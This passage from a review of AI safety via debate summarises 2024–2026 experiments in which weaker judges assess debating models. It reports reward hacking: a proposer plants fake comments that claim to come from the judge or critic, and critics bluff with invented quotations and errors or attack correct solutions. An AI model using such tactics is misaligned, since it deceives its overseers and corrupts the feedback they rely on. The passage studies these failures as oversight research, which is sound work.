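Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the consultant or one of the debaters defended the answer it would have given on its own. Judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges.

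Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the forced lying from both debate and consultancy. In debate, a proposer solved a problem, a critic decided whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

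They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to judging correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many more points judges scored with debate than with consultancy. The critics' rejection rates are calculated from the paper's counts. The last column shows, for debates that ended in a correct verdict, how often the judge had checked the solution themselves.

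| Debater / judge | Task | Critic rejected wrong solutions | Critic rejected correct solutions | Gain from debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 78% | 1% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grids | 49% | 3% | +15.7 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73% | 5% | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 47% | 4% | +1.4 | 31% |
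| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 63% | 16% | −0.2 | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. Most of the improvement in the three successful pairings came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash approved 49% of wrong solutions after hearing only the proposer, but 22% after a debate. None of the three judges rejected more correct solutions as a result.

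Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the criticism. In the two critic-judge pairings that gained nothing from debate, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, and there were only five pairings in total, the experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

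Changing only the judge, from Qwen3.5-35B to the same 122B model that played the debaters, reduced the gain from debate from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored about the same as the weaker one after debates but much better after consultancies, because it could find more of the errors unaided.

All of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, since judges who saw only the solution and that statement did as well as judges who also read the rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. These results support having a critic but give no evidence for the extra power that longer debates have in theory.

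### Judges who follow the critic

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and found that judges did better after debate than after consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. In one of the five, debate seems only to have avoided the harm that consultancy did. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 on mathematics after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution.

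Elasky and colleagues also looked at how judges responded to mistaken critics. The Qwen3.5-35B judge identified 87.5% of the cases it should have when the critic was right, but 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap could be because critics probably make more mistakes on hard problems, where judges would also struggle, but the researchers suspect that judges were often just approving the critic's verdict.

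A judge like that does well with a critic that is usually right and free to agree. In a zero-sum debate, the critic has to attack correct solutions too, because agreeing would mean losing. A commenter objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and said researchers should test real opponents. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues reported ordinary accuracy in reply, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three pairings that had improved in the original experiment.

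### Failing inputs and mismatched grids

An input that makes a program fail is an ideal short witness, because one failure refutes the claim that the program is correct. The critic can state the input in one line, and the judge can trace the program's steps on that input without understanding the rest of the code. The problem statement specifies the correct output, so the proposer has little room to dispute the failure. If the critic is lying and the program handles the input correctly, the same check reveals the lie.

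In one of Elasky and colleagues' tasks, a program had to build a tree, which is a branching structure of points. Each point's size is the number of points in its branch, including itself, and the sizes had to add up to a requested total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the top point has size 3 and the two below it have size 1 each. But the program rejected only totals below 3. A judge without a critic tried the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic explained the correct minimum, the judge checked what the program would do with a total of 3, found that it built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

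One wrong cell is also enough to refute a solution to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, because the solution must match the hidden answer in every cell. The judge can't see the hidden answer, but it can compare the solution with the examples. In one puzzle, the proposer's grid contained two copies of the starting pattern. The critic raised this objection and then dropped it, but the judge went back to the five examples, found the pattern only once in each, and rejected the solution.

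These witnesses help only if the judge checks them. In another programming task, the critic pointed out that the program failed when the input was 0. The gpt-oss judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special rule for 0 and approved the program with 99% confidence. A critic can also report a failure that doesn't exist. One critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program, reported the wrong output and repeated the mistake after the proposer corrected it.

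The test may also be wrong. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming problems, judges approved 90% of the solutions marked as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty problems and tests. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which is impossible, so it failed every correct program. They found faults in 646 of the 1,140 problems.

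### A few fact checks can help the liar

Judges can't always check the decisive fact, and checking other facts may mislead them. A researcher tested this in August 2026 with debates about invented worlds, so that judges couldn't know the answers from their training. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents, then 106 questions about them, each with a true answer and a plausible false one.

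Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, read the descriptions and debated each question three times. The judge was either another copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but it could ask another model whether they supported particular statements. That model was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

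| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

Without any checks, the larger judge was almost always right about worlds it knew nothing about. It may have relied partly on how detailed the answers were. In the published example, only the true answer included figures, which came from the description.

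With one or two checks, the same judge sided with the liar more than four times as often. The result for twenty checks comes from only 39 debates, while each smaller number of checks was tested in 318. A judge who was wrong 1.9% of the time would average fewer than one mistake in 39 debates, so this result doesn't show that twenty checks are better than none.

The researcher read the debates that judges got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes. One, which accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's cases, was that the judge checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater and got the answer "no". For example, it asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the party had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The right reply was "not addressed", but the judge received "no" and lost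 confidence in the honest side.

The smaller judge's mistakes mostly had a different cause. In about 80% of its cases, it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the liar, confirmed it, and concluded that the liar had the better argument. For example, a liar who claims that a blockade weakened a country can gain the judge's trust by correctly naming who controlled the mountain passes.

Better fact-checking would prevent many of the larger judge's mistakes, but not the smaller judge's, because the statements that judge checked were true. Both judges had to guess which statements were worth checking. In the human experiments with hidden stories, the debaters chose for the judge by quoting passages.

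## What happens when models are trained to win debates

If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, models trained to win debates should end up giving true answers, because false ones keep losing. Experiments with fixed models can't test this well, because a model that hasn't been trained to win may never use a trick that would fool the judge every time. Training is likely to find such a trick if it exists, because it reinforces whatever wins.

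The best measure of success is how often the trained model's opening answer is correct, since users would see only that answer. The judge can make many mistakes without ruining the training, as long as true answers win more often than false ones.

### Debaters trained on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from this kind of training. A 2023 attempt at Anthropic had found no significant improvement. In the 2024 study, the debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and argued about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. The researchers assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one.

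At each turn, the model being trained wrote two speeches. The researchers estimated how confident each would leave the judge in the model's side at the end of the debate, then trained the model to prefer the more successful one. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A consultant trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, persuading the judge 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

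The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as they did before training, which helps explain the improvement. But Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation contributed to it. When the judge read speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debates. Debates with one turn, in which nobody could reply, led to verdicts as accurate as those with two. The true answer probably won more often because the story contained better evidence for it. This advantage for honest debaters doesn't show that lies are easy to refute.

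### Imitating training by picking the winners

Training is expensive, so in 2026 researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, imitated it with best-of-N selection, which means generating many arguments and keeping the most successful. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged how likely each solution was to be right. The researchers chose the best of ten solutions to imitate training the proposer, and the most damaging of ten criticisms to imitate training the critic.

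The 28 questions included programming problems, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean. Without a critic, choosing the programs the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this and also made the judge harder to fool about the proofs. On the grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that extra criticisms helped a lot when the judge's scores were averaged over them, but that picking the most damaging one added little in most settings. The benefit therefore seems to come from having a critic rather than from the critic trying harder to win.

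The results on the programming problems suggest why the average effect was so small. Selecting better criticisms helped on five of the ten problems, where the critic could sometimes work out an input that made the program fail. It hurt on a problem where even the best criticisms contained no such input. In one of those criticisms, the critic tried two cases that might fail, admitted that the program handled both correctly, and still insisted that some other case would go wrong.

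Even a successful counterexample could contain a mistake. In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a tree with *N* arms of *M* points each and moves to a random neighbouring point at every step. The program had to calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point, and it used the wrong formula, *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1). One criticism included no input on which the formula failed, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another used the example of two arms of one point each, for which the formula gives 6. It gave the correct answer as 4 when it is 5, but the judge's estimate still fell to zero.

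The correct answer is 5. The walker takes one step to the first point, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other. The input exposes the program's error, but the judge accepted a wrong calculation as proof of it. A judge that does this might also accept a wrong calculation against a correct program.

Best-of-N selection can only choose among arguments the model already produces, while training can gradually develop new ones, including tricks that work on every question. The judge in these tests also answered with a single word, and the debaters couldn't reason privately before writing.

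### Google DeepMind's experiment with mathematics problems

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a much more capable model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.

In each debate, a proposer wrote a solution and a critic wrote a short criticism of it. A single model learned both roles and could reason privately before writing. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

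The judge voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The proposer could choose any answer, so it never had to defend a false one, but the critic gained only when the judge rejected the proposer's answer. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results.

Debate was compared with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge assessed solutions without a critic. In the other, the proposer was rewarded whenever its answer was correct, which shows roughly the best accuracy that could be expected. The table shows accuracy on problems that weren't used in training.

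| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The two-point gain is small and comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

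The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who don't know the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training. But debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of its examples taught the model to solve problems. Slower learning may explain part of the delay before the judge became less reliable.

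### What the proposer learned without a critic

When the judge worked alone, the proposer's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. The proposer learned to add comments to its solutions that declared them correct and appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the proposer's reasoning instead of checking it.

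In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of letters left over from 1 to 7, which gives 2⁷ = 128.

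The assumption is false. If letters 2 and 5 are left, the secretary could type letter 5 before letter 9 arrives, which makes the order 5, 9, 2. With *k* letters left over, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order, or it may already have been typed before lunch. Adding up these possibilities for every set of leftover letters gives 704. The order 5, 9, 2 would have refuted the solution in one line, but there was no critic to point it out. The judge accepted the solution, which included the remark "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name in the instructions.

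The proposer didn't develop this habit when it faced a real critic, although it still took shortcuts. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly how the critic prevented the habit. A critic can contradict a fake comment, and the judge may also pay more attention when it has a specific objection to check.

When the proposer trained on only a fifth of the problems, its skill at winning the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than its skill at finding correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to make the same mistakes on every problem, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. This matters for Irving and colleagues' claim because a liar can reuse one trick thousands of times. The trick may be hard to invent, but reusing it takes almost no effort, as with the ring attack on KataGo. The critic has to learn an equally general reply.

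### Proposers told to lie, and judges told not to think

Kenton and colleagues also instructed some proposers to give convincing wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower but peaked at about the same level as before, because the proposers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

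This is some of the most direct evidence for the claim, but it has two weaknesses. The proposers also abandoned the instruction to lie when there was no critic, so the judge alone was enough to make lying a losing strategy at first. And an instruction to lie is much easier to train away than a learned habit of lying.

In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems itself. This judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped even more. With the reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, replies had made no difference. Longer debates therefore helped when the judge had more to learn from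 them, a benefit that fixed-model experiments had mostly failed to show.

Kenton and colleagues disagree with Arcadia Alignment about whether the critic needs training. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic worked no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The two results may be compatible. A proposer that trains for long enough can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed critic, just as it can with a fixed judge, but choosing the best of ten solutions may be too little optimization to find those weaknesses.

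### When refuting the truth becomes easy too

Debate worked in this experiment only because the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless the players are restricted in some way.

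In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think the critic has an advantage because it moves second. The proposer's solution has to survive any criticism, while the critic can adapt its criticism to the solution.

This violates the fourth condition from the first section, that spurious objections to true answers work less well than real objections to false ones. The critic easily refuted lies, but it could also convince the judge that true answers were wrong, so the proposer gained almost nothing by being right. In the rough model from the first section, if the critic finds 90% of real flaws and the judge upholds 98% of those but also 95% of spurious objections, the advantage of telling the truth is only 0.027.

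That advantage would be hard for training to detect. A standard statistical test would need about 750 debates about true answers and 750 about false ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. If the judge upheld 90% of real flaws and 30% of spurious objections, about ten debates of each kind would be enough.

Word limits reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even under instructions to put the truth ahead of winning and confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. The normal judge usually rejected these complaints. In one debate, the critic said a correct solution had mishandled a case in which the first term of a sequence was zero.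 The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed that the case gave no solution and sided with the proposer.

The weakened judge couldn't check objections this way, and the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. This judge was easily persuaded, even though it had the solution in front of it, which should make an invented quotation easy to expose. When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the judge, it invented arithmetic errors too, and training didn't correct this. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

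Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very troubled by a dishonest critic, as long as its attacks push the proposer towards correct first answers. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit that bluffing doesn't inspire confidence, and that a word limit strict enough to prevent it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

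They give up part of what Irving and colleagues hoped for in 2018, which was that both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium. A critic that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution cannot win honestly when the solution is correct. Under the 2018 rules, both debaters could give the same answer, so neither had to attack a true one.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

A critic could rely on spurious objections because it can't find real ones. To test this, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether each solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for making the judge reach the correct verdict.

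The critic could therefore tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble conveying what it knew. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its initial opinion too rarely. The slow progress fits the view of Elasky and colleagues that a critic that recognises correct solutions isn't enough if the judge doesn't use the criticism well.

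The rules also made the judge's job harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer, as Kempe's proof about map colouring did. So after the critic points out a real flaw, the judge may still have to solve the problem to find out whether the flaw makes the answer wrong. Kenton and colleagues say this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which comes from letting the judge check only one small step.

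For example, in a problem about the smallest possible value of an expression, the proposer calculated the value at a point that no positive numbers can reach, and got about 15.86. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences. The judge confirmed it by showing that an equation would need three equal solutions at that point. This is possible only if a certain sum equals 3, but the proposer's sum was about 3.62.

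That refuted the argument but didn't show that the answer was wrong. The judge then wrote pages of algebra trying to find the true minimum, which is about 15.97, and gave up. It rejected the answer because the reasoning was flawed. The verdict was correct, but the same approach would have rejected a correct answer if the proposer had made a harmless mistake in reaching it. Having the judge assess the reasoning instead of the answer would avoid the extra work but have the same problem.

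### Similar critics in a smaller experiment

Another team published a training experiment in 2026 that also used competition mathematics, a proposer, a critic and a weaker judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model. The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy fell between the levels reached by training without a critic and by training on true answers.

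In debates with four turns, however, the judge's verdicts began to disagree with the truth much more often after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in harsh language. It also learned to praise a solution in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, showed the same trend more slowly.

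The proposer kept improving even though the judge increasingly rejected its correct solutions. Training compares a model's attempts with each other, so a correct solution that usually loses can still receive more reward than an incorrect one that loses even more often. This works only while correct solutions lose less often than incorrect ones, and that difference had apparently disappeared in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits.

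The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Google DeepMind | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Debaters' skill before training | Solved just under two-thirds of the problems | Could already solve most of the easier problems used |
| Limit on each criticism | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
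| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer in debates with a reply | Critic |
| Effect on the judge | Reliable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the second row. They think the other team had to restrict its model's reasoning artificially because the problems were too easy for it. The length limit may matter at least as much, since their own critic dominated the debate when it had no length limit. The Qwen team reported only one run of each method, so chance could also explain some of the difference. It suggested penalising a critic whose objection the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

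### A first attempt at training a prover and an estimator

The prover-estimator rules were designed to stop a debater from winning with an error that neither side can find. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to follow these rules on questions about long stories. A stronger model checked the final sub-claim in place of a person. Their models were versions of Llama with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

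Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, so judging one gave little evidence about the original answer. Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions failed in practice, including that the estimator gives accurate probabilities, that arguments are stable and that each player learns to respond well to the other. They describe this as a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training.

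Their experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion. In the main runs, they updated the prover once every five rounds for at most 100 rounds, so it had only about 20 updates to learn from. They also trained the estimator directly on the stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the theory it learns from a zero-sum game against the prover. Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the theory. They didn't test arguments with hidden flaws, because their models couldn't yet produce coherent arguments even without hidden flaws.
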